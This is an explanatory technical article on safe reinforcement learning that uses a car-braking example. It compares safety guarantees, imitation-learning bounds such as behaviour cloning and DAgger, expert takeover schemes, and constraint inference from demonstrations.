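# Safe reinforcement learning from expert demonstrations and dynamics models: what each assumption buys and what it costs

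## Why safety during learning needs prior knowledge

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the *state* of its surroundings, takes an *action*, and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result. Its *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities over actions. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the total reward over the *horizon*, the number of steps that count. Safe reinforcement learning aims to do this without causing harm. Harm is hardest to prevent during learning, before the agent has found out which actions are dangerous.

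The *dynamics* are the function that gives the next state, or its probabilities, from the current state and action. A *dynamics model* is somebody's prediction of that function, and it can be wrong. A Markov decision process puts the pieces together: a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics $P(s' \mid s,a)$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a horizon $H$ and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

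$$V_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H} \gamma^h\, r(s_h, a_h)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less.

At the start the agent does not know $P$, so it has to explore. A common method, epsilon-greedy exploration, usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one. In a video game, the worst result is a lost life. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that a robot helicopter exploring this way can fly into the ground, and that neither random exploration nor optimistic exploration, which treats unexplored actions as promising, tries to avoid such crashes.

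The usual way to include safety in the problem is to use a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ that penalises unsafe steps and a budget $\xi$. The agent must maximise $V_r(\pi)$ subject to $V_c(\pi) \le \xi$, where $V_c$ is the expected total cost, computed like $V_r$ but with its own discount factor. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) say this formulation is popular because cost has the same mathematical form as reward, so an algorithm can conveniently optimise a weighted sum of the two. Most methods for constrained Markov decision processes use cumulative cost, according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

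### A car and a wall

Suppose a car is driving straight towards a wall. The state is its distance $d$ from the wall and its speed $v$. The action is how hard to accelerate or brake, up to a maximum braking deceleration $b$. The car is rewarded for getting close to the wall quickly, as in a parking task. Harm means reaching $d = 0$ with $v > 0$.

Under full braking the car takes $v/b$ seconds to stop, at an average speed of $v/2$, so it covers $v^2/(2b)$ metres. It can therefore stop in time only if

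$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The states that satisfy this inequality form the *safe set*. From each of these states, some available control keeps the car out of harm indefinitely. The safe set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. For example, a car heading for the wall at 20 m/s from 10 metres away has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash.

Suppose a car's true braking deceleration $b$ is 6 m/s², but the engineer's dynamics model uses 8 m/s². At 20 m/s the car needs 33.3 metres to stop, while the model predicts 25, so a safety check built on the model accepts some states from which the car will crash.

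### Three guarantees that are easy to confuse

A claim that some learning method is "safe" usually refers to one of three things, and the differences between them are large.

**Expected cost within a budget** is the constraint $V_c(\pi) \le \xi$ above. It limits the average cost over many episodes, where an episode is one run from start to finish.

Requiring the **probability of any failure to be at most $p$** means that the agent must avoid unsafe states for the whole horizon with probability at least $1-p$. The requirement has to include the horizon because small risks at each step add up. An agent with an independent 0.1% chance of failure at each step has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 steps.

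A safe set is **forward invariant** if a state that starts in the set is certain to stay there at every later step, not just on average or with high probability. For the car, the margin $d - v^2/(2b)$ stays constant under full braking because both terms shrink at the rate $v$. Any policy that brakes fully as soon as the margin reaches zero therefore makes the safe set forward invariant, provided it computes the margin with the true $b$.

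A policy can meet a budget on expected cost and still have a high probability of failure. Suppose episodes last 100 steps, each unsafe step costs 1, and the budget is an expected cost of 1 per episode. A policy that takes exactly one unsafe step in every episode meets the budget, but its failure probability is 100%. Another policy stays safe in 99 episodes out of 100 and spends all of the remaining one in unsafe states. Its expected cost is also 1, so it meets the budget equally well, but its failure probability is only 1%.

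Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, use an even smaller example with two actions. Going left earns reward and does one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. An agent that goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ at each step does $c$ units of damage on average. When $c = 1$, it goes left with probability $1/2$, so half the episodes end with no damage and one in eight ends with three units or more. To keep damage below a fixed limit in every episode while going left as often as the limit allows, the agent must remember how much damage it has already done, which a policy that looks only at the current state cannot do.

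If a crash ends the episode, its cost can be incurred only once. When that cost is 1 and is not discounted, the expected cost equals the probability of failure. Discounting breaks this equality. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash at step 1,000 has a weight of about 0.00004, so a car that is certain to hit the wall at that step still meets a discounted cost budget of 0.001.

In the other direction the relation is better behaved. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps (the union bound), so an undiscounted budget of $\delta$ forces the failure probability down to $\delta$. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out what discounting does to this. They allow an average cost of $\delta/(T+1)$ per step, with $T$ the final step, and show that the failure probability is then at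 most $\delta\,\kappa(\gamma)$, where

$$\kappa(\gamma) = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T} \gamma^{-k}.$$

For $\delta = 5\%$, $T = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ this comes to 8.6%, which is tolerable. For $T = 1{,}000$ the bound is above 100% and therefore uninformative. Even the undiscounted version is only a sufficient condition. The policy above with one disastrous episode in a hundred would meet a 5% limit on failure probability but exceed an expected-cost budget of 0.05. This is a first example of *conservatism*, where a guarantee rules out safe behaviour because the method cannot prove it safe.

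Forward invariance is the strongest of the three and needs the most restrictive assumptions about the environment. If random disturbances are unbounded, no bounded set is forward invariant, because each step has some chance of taking the system outside it. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) assumes Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, and proves that a constraint on expected cost holds with high probability.

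All three guarantees must also specify when they hold. Wachi and colleagues sort algorithms by whether safety holds during training or only after convergence, and methods built on cumulative cost mostly aim for safety after convergence. Castellano and colleagues point out that the number of violations during training may be unbounded with such methods. This hardly matters for a simulated robot, but a car that learns on a road needs a guarantee that holds during training.

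### Two environments that agree so far

There is a short argument that an agent that starts with no knowledge cannot have any of these guarantees during learning. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue informally in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that an action the agent has never tried may be very good or disastrous, and that the agent cannot tell from its experience which to expect.

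Two environments can agree on everything the agent has observed but differ in one untried action, which is harmless in the first and fatal in the second. The agent's behaviour can depend only on its history, which is the same in both environments until it tries the action. The probability $q$ that it ever tries the action is therefore also the same in both, and in the fatal environment it fails with probability at least $q$. Guaranteeing a failure probability of at most $p$ in both environments thus requires $q \le p$. When $p$ is small, the agent almost never tries the action, even in the harmless environment, where it misses any reward the action would have brought.

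Suppose the car has only ever braked gently, at 3 m/s² or less. Its observations so far are consistent with a maximum deceleration $b$ of either 6 or 8 m/s². If the car brakes fully at 20 m/s, 28 metres from the wall, it stops with 3 metres to spare if $b$ is 8, but hits the wall at 8 m/s if $b$ is 6.

The argument has four premises, and each of them can fail:

- The agent learns what an action does only by taking it. A supervisor who answers questions breaks this premise, and so does a manual. Amodei and colleagues ask whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers.
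- The harm is permanent. Most learning theory assumes the opposite, as Plaut and colleagues note: either no action has irreversible effects, or somebody resets the agent at the start of each episode. This is reasonable in a simulator.
- The guarantee has to hold in each environment separately. A designer who gives the fatal environment odds of one in a million can accept the average risk, but then those odds are knowledge that the designer brought along.
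- Nothing known in advance rules out either environment.

Refusing to try the action also has consequences. In a car moving at 20 m/s, doing nothing can be fatal. An agent can stay safe by sticking to familiar behaviour only if it knows that some of that behaviour is safe, and on its first step it has no familiar behaviour. If any one of its $n$ actions could be the fatal one, then in the worst case its first step is fatal with probability at least $1/n$.

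A good objection is that the fourth premise is false in practice. In real environments, similar states behave similarly, so an agent can approach danger gradually and stop when things get worse. Most of the methods that work depend on some form of this assumption, but it is itself prior knowledge, and it holds only over a limited range.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) shows exactly how far knowledge of one safe input extends. The agent receives an input $x$ and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy whose reward is at most 1 and can be arbitrarily negative. The similarity premise is a Lipschitz condition: the commit reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs. If the agent knows that committing at the origin earns 1, then it knows that committing is harmless within a distance of $1/L$. Farther away, committing could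 help or do harm. The proof uses two reward functions that are both compatible with what the agent knows. Committing always earns 1 under the first and $1 - L\lVert x\rVert$ under the second, where $\lVert x \rVert$ is the distance from the origin. Suppose there are $T$ rounds and every input is at distance $T$ from the origin. An agent that never commits loses $T$ under the first function, and an agent that commits even once loses at least $LT - 1$ under the second. With $L = 1$ and $T = 1{,}000$, these losses are 1,000 and 999, so if a coin flip picks the reward function, the agent expects to lose at least 499.5 whatever it does. This minimum expected loss grows in proportion to $T$, so no algorithm can learn to avoid it.

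In the car example, assuming similarity helps much more because the assumption is stronger. If $b$ is the same at every speed and place, and is at least 1 m/s², a full-braking test at 5 m/s takes at most 12.5 metres. The agent can therefore run the test safely 100 metres from the wall and learn $b$ for all speeds. But if the road is wet near the wall, $b$ is not the same everywhere, and the test result is misleading.

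Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can ask a mentor for help, and that the mentor's action in a similar situation is almost as safe as the mentor's action in the current one. Even then, they prove that in general an agent either keeps asking for help at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can avoid both only when the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn and that the agent knows in advance.

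Applied researchers reached the same conclusion earlier and less formally. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) observes that an agent exploring at random must visit an undesirable state before it can label it undesirable, and proposes using a teacher's demonstrations to supply the missing knowledge. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) adds a formal negative result for environments where the agent can destroy itself.

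### The 2016 list of remedies

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) includes both demonstrations and models in its list of remedies for unsafe exploration. In light of the argument above, most of the remedies on that list are sources of prior knowledge.

| Remedy | How it works | What has to be known already |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-sensitive criteria | Optimise the worst case, or penalise variance, instead of the average | Which bad outcomes are possible |
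| Demonstrations | Learn from recordings of an expert and explore only near the resulting policy | How a competent expert behaves |
| Simulated exploration | Make the dangerous mistakes in a simulator, then act cautiously in reality | A simulator close enough to reality |
| Bounded exploration | Explore freely where even the worst action is recoverable | The region, or a model that predicts when an action leaves it |
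| Trusted policy oversight | Allow only actions from which a trusted policy can recover | The trusted policy and a model |
| Human oversight | Ask a person before a risky action | Which actions are risky enough to ask about |

Unlike the other approaches, risk-sensitive criteria don't give the agent any beliefs about danger. They change how it acts on the beliefs it already has, so on their own they don't answer the two-environments argument. Amodei and colleagues also discuss hard-coding safe behavior, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Amodei and colleagues thought that unlikely for, say, an agent that runs a power grid. They were also cautious about simulators and expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary.

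Ten years later the ideas are much the same but are stated more precisely. Wendl and colleagues represent prior knowledge as a set of plausible dynamics models that must contain the true dynamics. The set can come from recorded data, or from a simulator $\mu_0$ with a stated limit $u$ on its error. In the second case, it contains every function $f$ with $|f - \mu_0| \le u$. They require the cost constraint to hold in every episode of learning, including the first. An engineer can check the assumption against the car. If the engineer writes "$b = 8$, give or take 2", the assumption holds, because the true value, 6, is just inside the range. With "give or take 1", the true car is outside the set, and no guarantee derived from the set applies to it.

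## Copying an expert, and how far the expert's safety carries over

The simplest way to use recordings of an expert is to copy the expert's actions. *Behaviour cloning* uses ordinary supervised learning to train a policy to predict the expert's action from the state at each recorded step. It needs no reward function and no exploration. In the car example, a good driver parks in front of the wall a few hundred times, and a program learns to predict how the driver uses the pedals at each distance and speed.

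The copy's error $e$ is the probability, averaged over the steps of an episode, that the learner would choose a different action from the expert in the states the expert visits. The demonstrations contain only those states, so a low $e$ is no evidence of how the learner behaves in other states.

### From copying error to failure probability

Suppose the actions are discrete (brake, coast or accelerate), the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the expert fails with probability $p_E$ over $T$ steps. To bound the learner's failure probability, we consider the case where the expert drives and the learner rides as a passenger.

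- The expert drives for $T$ steps. At each step the learner names the action it would take, without taking it. At step $t$ it disagrees with the expert with probability $e_t$, and the average of the $e_t$ is $e$.
- By the union bound, the learner disagrees at least once in the episode with probability at most $e_1 + \dots + e_T = Te$.
- In an episode with no disagreement, handing the learner the controls would have changed nothing. It would have taken the same actions in the same states, so it fails only if the expert fails.

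It follows that

$$P(\text{learner fails}) \le p_E + Te.$$

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove a more general version. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and $R$, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most $R$ times the probability that the two disagree anywhere in the episode. The bound on failure probability is the special case where $R = 1$, with a reward of 1 for a safe episode and 0 for an unsafe one.

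The bound is worse for costs that accumulate. If every unsafe step has a cost of up to 1, an early disagreement can lead to unsafe steps for the rest of the episode, with a total cost of up to $T$. Multiplying this by the probability $Te$ of any disagreement gives an extra cost of up to $T^2e$. This is *compounding error*, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that it does grow this fast in the worst case. They cite a problem in which a program predicts each output in a sequence from the previous one. With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the program makes one mistake on average if it is always given the correct previous output. When it has to use its own previous output, their formula gives about 284 mistakes.

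| Copying error $e$ | Added failure probability, $T = 100$ | Added failure probability, $T = 1{,}000$ | Added cost, $T = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10% | 100% | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 10% | 100 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |

If a copy agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time, its bound over 1,000 steps is 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. A 1% bound needs $e = 0.00001$, or one disagreement in 100,000 steps.

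The learner may be safe even when the bound is uninformative, because the derivation counts every disagreement with the expert as a failure, and most disagreements in a parking manoeuvre are harmless. But the learner probably won't stay on the expert's path. Independent disagreements at 0.1% per step add up as the small failure risks did earlier, so 63% of episodes contain at least one. The outcome then depends on how the learner acts in states that the demonstrations may not cover.

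### What 300 clean demonstrations can establish

The value of $p_E$ also needs evidence. Suppose an engineer has 300 independent recordings of the expert and none contains a failure. If the expert's true failure probability per episode is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{300}$, which equals 5% when $p$ is 0.99%. The recordings therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. For $n$ recordings without a failure, the limit is roughly $3/n$, so establishing a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 recordings and 0.01% takes about 30,000. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

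The calculation's assumptions are easily violated. Three hundred runs by one driver on a dry afternoon are evidence only about dry afternoons. And if the person who compiled the recordings removed the bad runs, the absence of failures is not evidence about $p$.

The same arithmetic can bound the learner's failure rate without putting the learner in control. The test uses 300 demonstrations that played no part in training or in choosing among trained policies, and checks at every step whether the learner would have done what the expert did. The learner can fail only in episodes where the expert fails or the two disagree. If neither happens in any of the 300, the learner's failure rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence, whatever the horizon. Each episode counts as only one test, even if it has 1,000 steps, because steps within an episode depend on each other.

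This test carries little risk but is hard to pass. A learner with $e = 0.001$ and episodes of 1,000 steps will almost certainly differ from the expert at least once over several episodes, and the engineer then has to argue that the difference was harmless.

### When the horizon drops out of the bound

Like expected cost, $e$ is an average, so very different patterns of error can give the same value. An error of 0.001 over 1,000 steps could mean one disagreement with the expert in every episode, or disagreement at every step of one episode in 1,000. The bound $Te$ is 100% in both cases, but in the second the learner leaves the expert's path in only 0.1% of episodes.

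Foster and colleagues show that this slack matters. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner by $\log(1/q)$ when it gave the expert's actual action a probability of $q$. (Developers of language models train them with the same loss.) For a deterministic expert and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the $n$ demonstrations,

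$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $J$ is expected total reward, $\pi^*$ the expert and $\hat\pi$ the copy. The horizon doesn't appear. With $R = 1$, a million candidate policies and $\delta = 5\%$, about 14,000 demonstrations hold the added failure probability to 1%, whether an episode lasts a hundred steps or a million. The earlier analysis needed a number of demonstrations that grew in proportion to $T$. The figure is much higher than 300 because it is a guarantee in advance for whichever policy the training picks, whereas the 300-episode test checks one finished policy.

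If the expert sometimes acts at random, the bound has an extra term that shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The variance of the expert's total reward limits the size of this term. That variance is at most $p_E$ for an expert who fails with probability $p_E$, so the term is small if the expert is very safe.

The most important assumption is *realizability*, which means that the set $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy. The size of $\Pi$ also must not grow quickly with the horizon, which is reasonable when one network handles all time steps. If even the best policy in $\Pi$ disagrees with the expert at a rate of $\varepsilon$ per step, the bound again includes a term of order $RT\varepsilon$. More data doesn't reduce this term, and in general no analysis of standard cloning can remove it.

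Foster and colleagues ensured realizability by giving the copy the same network architecture as the expert, which was itself a trained network. Longer horizons did not noticeably hurt the copy on a simulated walking figure or an Atari game. They did hurt it on a task of closing brackets in the right order, which the researchers attribute to longer sequences needing a more complex expert. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that the performance of cloning depends strongly on the horizon in simulated bodies under partial observability, where an observation doesn't reveal the whole state. It suggests that the more fundamental cause may be a mismatch between the policy class and the expert, rather than a shortage of data. Nobody can guarantee that a network can represent a human driver's policy, so it is prudent to assume that the horizon still matters for human demonstrations.

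### Continuous actions

A real brake pedal can be pressed by any amount, so if the driver brakes at 5.37 m/s² and the copy at 5.36, they count as disagreeing. This will happen at practically every step, which makes $e$ about 1 and the bound $p_E + Te$ useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example. If an unknown function on the interval from 0 to 1 has slope at most 1, a learner that sees $n$ exact samples of it can predict it to within about $1/n$, but in the worst case the probability that its prediction is exactly right is zero.

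So the error has to be a distance, and the safety of the copy depends on whether small distances stay small. Simchowitz and colleagues assume conditions that look favourable. The dynamics are deterministic and smooth, and so is the expert. The system is also exponentially stable: if two runs start at $x_1$ and $x_1'$ with actions $u_k$ and $u_k'$, then for some constant $C \ge 1$ and some $\rho < 1$,

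$$\lVert x_{t+1} - x_{t+1}'\rVert \le C\rho^{t}\lVert x_1 - x_1'\rVert + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\lVert u_k - u_k'\rVert.$$

The effects of old disturbances fade both when the system runs on fixed inputs (open loop) and when the expert is steering it (closed loop). The learner doesn't know the dynamics and must return a "simple" policy, meaning a smooth function of the current state alone, plus at most random noise with the same distribution in every state.

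Under these conditions they construct problems where the learner can fit the demonstrations to an error of order $\epsilon_n$, which shrinks as $n$ grows, but where its extra cost when it acts is at least

$$C_2 \min\{1.05^{T}\epsilon_n,\ 1/(ML^2)\}.$$

Here $C_2$ is a constant, and $L$ and $M$ limit how steeply and how sharply the learned policy may change. The factor $1.05^T$ reaches 1,000 after 142 steps, so collecting enough data to halve the copying error allows only about 14 more steps. If the system is unstable without the expert's control, the factor becomes $2^T$ and the result no longer requires the restriction to simple policies. Every method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations then fails on some problem in the class.

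#### Why small errors can grow in a stable system

In the core of the construction, the state consists of two numbers, and the expert's demonstrations vary only the second. Two different systems, each with its own expert, produce identical demonstrations. The learner must choose the strength $a$ of its reaction to the first number, but the demonstrations contain no information about $a$.

For one setting of the construction, each step multiplies the first number by $1.4 + a$ in system 1 and by $-0.9 + a$ in system 2. The expert for system 1 uses $a = -1.4$ and the expert for system 2 uses $a = 0.9$, so each cancels the deviation in one step. But system 1 is stable only if $a$ is below $-0.4$, and system 2 only if $a$ is above $-0.1$, so no value stabilizes both. The best compromise, $a = -0.25$, makes deviations grow by 15% per step in either system, so a 1 mm error becomes about a metre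 after 50 steps.

Doing nothing would have been safe in both systems. The part of the expert's behaviour that the learner copied correctly destabilises system 1, because it cancels the coupling between the two numbers that had kept the system stable. The initial deviation comes from a separate, harder region of the state space, where the learner can only fit the expert approximately.

Simchowitz and colleagues also ran this construction. As training went on, the learned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but it performed worse when it was allowed to act, so choosing a policy by held-out error alone would have meant choosing a worse one. Purely random actions did better than every learned policy.

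This is a worst case, and errors don't explode in every continuous task. The walking figure in the experiments of Foster and colleagues also has continuous actions, and longer horizons did little harm to its performance. But in the worst-case construction, the demonstrations fit both systems equally well, so the engineer can't use them to determine which one the robot is in. Knowing the dynamics would identify the true system and let the learner restrict itself to policies that are stable on it, which is one reason to combine demonstrations with a model.

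Rounding the actions to a finite list makes exact agreement with the expert possible again, but it adds a rounding error that can grow. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that the effect of this error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the dynamics are stable and the policy satisfies a probabilistic form of smoothness.

### Chunks and noise

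Two common practices in robot learning avoid the exponential growth, each under its own assumptions. In *action chunking*, the policy looks at the state once, predicts the next several actions, and carries them out without looking again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can help. In the construction above, the harm came from the learner constantly reacting to its own deviations. If the system is stable in open loop, deviations fade while the chunk plays out. The paper proves that, with long enough chunks, the total squared deviation from the expert is at most a constant times the copying error, however long the horizon. Besides open-loop stability, the proof assumes that the learned policy is stable on the dynamics it implicitly predicts.

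The robot has to execute the chunk, because predicting it and then using only the first action doesn't help. On a simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks greatly raised the success rate. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that isn't stable in open loop, chunking severely hurt performance. The car isn't stable in open loop either, since two cars whose speeds differ by 1 m/s keep drifting apart under the same pedal inputs. At 20 m/s, a chunk of eight actions lasting 0.1 seconds each also means driving 16 metres without responding to new observations.

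*Noise injection* changes the demonstrations instead. It adds small random disturbances to the expert's actions as they are executed, but records the actions the expert intended. The disturbances push the robot off the expert's usual path in the directions where control errors would push it, so the recordings cover those states and show how the expert recovers. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing disturbed and undisturbed runs. For disturbances of size $\sigma$ and an even mixture, the squared deviation is at most of order $T/\sigma^2$ times the copying error. The bound holds even if the system is unstable on its own, as long as the expert stabilises it.

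On HalfCheetah, noise injection performed as well as methods that repeatedly query the expert, and the learner never had to act during data collection. However, the labels have to be the expert's intended actions, because training on the disturbed actions was catastrophic at high noise levels.

This method has two safety problems. Its guarantee requires a smooth expert, so it doesn't cover one who coasts until the stopping margin is zero and then brakes fully. The method also requires someone to disturb the expert while the expert is controlling a real machine, which is hazardous near the wall.

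More recent work makes the case for chunking less clear. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) derives a growth factor of order $(k+1)^{T/k}$ for chunks of $k$ actions under deterministic, smooth dynamics. This is far below $2^T$ but still exponential in $T$ for a fixed $k$, and a policy that reacts to older states achieves the same reduction. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) finds that compounding error markedly affected the best chunk length only with its smallest dataset, of 100 demonstrations. Whether the expert's actions depended on earlier history had a larger effect. An improvement from chunking therefore does not show that a robot's errors have stopped growing.

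Stability can also come from a robot's low-level controller. Many robot arms have a fast one that tracks the positions the policy commands, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this is why chunking works on them. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) derives finite-horizon failure bounds that depend on the gain of such a controller, which is how strongly it corrects a position error. Two robots running the same cloned policy can therefore have different failure rates if their controllers have different gains.

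### DAgger: labels for the learner's own states

A more direct remedy is to ask the expert about the states that the learner actually reaches. Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which works in rounds:

1. The expert provides demonstrations, and the learner clones them.
2. The learner acts, and visits whatever states its own policy leads to.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action the expert would have taken there.
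4. The learner adds the labelled states to all earlier data, retrains, and returns to step 2.

In one variant, the expert controls a fraction of the steps in early rounds, and this fraction shrinks over time. The final policy is the one that performs best on a validation test after the last round.

The improved bound comes from replacing the expert with the learner one step at a time. Consider a policy that lets the learner act for $t$ steps and then hands over to the expert for good. Moving the handover one step later matters only if the learner's action at that step differs from the expert's. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, in any state the learner reaches. Adding up all $T$ moves gives

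$$J_c(\hat\pi) \le J_c(\pi^*) + uTe',$$

where $J_c$ is expected total cost and $e'$ is the error on the learner's own states. If $T = 1{,}000$, $e' = 0.001$ and $u = 5$, the extra cost is at most 5, compared with 1,000 under the cloning bound.

The advantage over cloning depends on $u$, the *recoverability* of the task. If the expert can recover from any single mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small. It can be as large as $T$ if one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, and then the advantage disappears. When the cost is the probability of failure, $u$ is at most 1 and measures how much one wrong action can raise that probability if the expert takes over right afterwards.

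Recoverability varies across the safe set. Suppose the car moves at 20 m/s, its true braking deceleration is 6 m/s², and the worst action is to accelerate at 3 m/s² for 0.1 seconds. This uses up about 3 metres of stopping margin. If the car had 10 metres of margin, the expert can still stop and $u$ is zero, but if it had only 1 metre, a crash is certain and $u$ is 1. Because the condition covers every state the learner reaches, one visit to the edge of the safe set is enough to spoil the bound.

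The theorem for DAgger itself adds a constant to this bound when the number of rounds is roughly proportional to $uT$. The constant is negligible for a cost in the hundreds, but for a failure probability it could exceed the rest of the bound, and shrinking it takes many more rounds. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that the bound also depends on the learner being able to achieve low error on the states it visits, which finite data doesn't guarantee.

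Foster and colleagues prove that, when realizability holds, no interactive method can beat cloning with the logarithmic loss across all policy classes. DAgger can still do better in particular cases. In one of their examples, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step, so an interactive learner can avoid learning the first action. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) makes the related point that, with interaction, it is enough for the learner's model to represent the expert's value function (the total reward to expect from each state), which is often simpler than the expert's policy. Since realizability is doubtful for human experts, interaction probably helps more in practice than Foster and colleagues' result suggests.

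DAgger requires the learner to visit the states its own mistakes lead to. The expert's labels are valuable because they come from states that a competent driver would have avoided, but a label that arrives after a crash doesn't prevent it. In the early rounds, the learner drives with its worst policies. DAgger's guarantee therefore covers the final policy and not the training that produced it. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where leaving the track or losing a life harms nobody.

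### Letting the expert take over

Several variants of DAgger try to collect expert corrections without letting the learner cause accidents. In human-gated versions, such as HG-DAgger, a person watches the learner and takes control when something looks wrong, so safety depends partly on that person's reaction time. At 20 m/s, a driver who needs one second to react must decide to intervene at least 20 metres before the stopping margin runs out, when nothing has visibly gone wrong yet. Intervening earlier is safer but also keeps the learner away from the states where it most needs corrections.

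In robot-gated versions, the learner decides when to ask the expert for help. ThriftyDAgger, as *Physical AI* describes it, requests help when several policies trained for the same task disagree, which is a sign of an unfamiliar state, or when the estimated probability of completing the task is low. Thresholds on these two estimates determine how often the expert has to step in. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) likewise aims to reduce the human's workload by requesting guidance only when the learner needs it.

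Safety during training then depends on the accuracy of the gate, which can miss a mistake when policies trained on the same recordings all choose the same wrong action. Suppose 63% of training episodes contain a mistake that would be fatal without help, and the gate catches 99% of them. About 0.6% of episodes still end in an accident, and the chance of at least one accident over 500 episodes is 96%. This fits the earlier result of Plaut and colleagues on learners that ask for help too rarely.

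Interventions also provide information beyond the corrected action. When the expert could step in but doesn't, the learner's behaviour was presumably acceptable, and some methods give these periods extra weight in training. A takeover marks a state that the expert was unwilling to let continue. *MILE* (2025) models how the expert decides whether to intervene. Ordinary demonstrations provide such evidence only indirectly, through the states the expert never visits, and inferring from it which states are forbidden is a separate problem.

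## Inferring what is forbidden from demonstrations

Behaviour cloning teaches the learner to copy the expert's action in each state, which is little help if the learner has a different goal. A driver who has only turned left and right at a junction has not shown how to go straight on. But the driver followed rules that apply in every direction, such as keeping a distance from other cars. Constraint inference estimates these rules from the demonstrations, so that the learner can pursue its own reward while following them.

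Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the idea with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but a lion is on it. The simulator contains no lion, so an agent trained there takes the lower bridge. The expert knows about the lion and takes the longer route. A learner can infer from this apparently poor choice that it should avoid the lower bridge, without ever meeting the lion.

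### What has to be true of the expert

Suppose a delivery driver goes from a depot to a hospital every morning. The bridge takes 10 minutes, the ring road 12 and the hill road 17, and she takes the ring road in every recording. To conclude that the bridge is forbidden, we have to assume that she never breaks the rules, wants to arrive quickly, usually picks the best permitted route, knows which roads are dangerous, and avoids the bridge because of the rules.

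She might instead avoid the bridge out of habit, because she learned the route before it opened. The recordings would look the same, and the learner would lose two minutes per trip for no benefit. Or she might avoid it because of a toll that she pays herself. If the reward function counts only minutes, the learner would wrongly infer that the bridge is forbidden. Both errors are conservative. More recordings of the same driver don't correct them, but a recording of another careful driver crossing the bridge would.

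Other failures make the learner less safe. If the driver doesn't know that the bridge is too weak for vans, she uses it, and as long as it holds, her recordings are evidence that crossing is allowed. A single illegal crossing in 300 mornings can have the same effect, because methods that infer absolute prohibitions discard any constraint that a demonstration breaks.

Her recordings contain almost no evidence about the hill road. She would avoid it anyway because it is slow.

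These cases illustrate an *identifiability* problem, in which different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to assume the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. This gives a definite answer but errs toward risk, because it permits anything the demonstrations give no strong reason to forbid.

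### The most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat constraint inference as a probability calculation. They assume that the expert takes a trajectory $\xi$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R(\xi)}$, where $R(\xi)$ is its total reward and $\beta$ measures how reliably the expert picks the better option. This maximum-entropy model matches the expert's average features (measured quantities such as distance travelled) and is otherwise as random as possible, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains.

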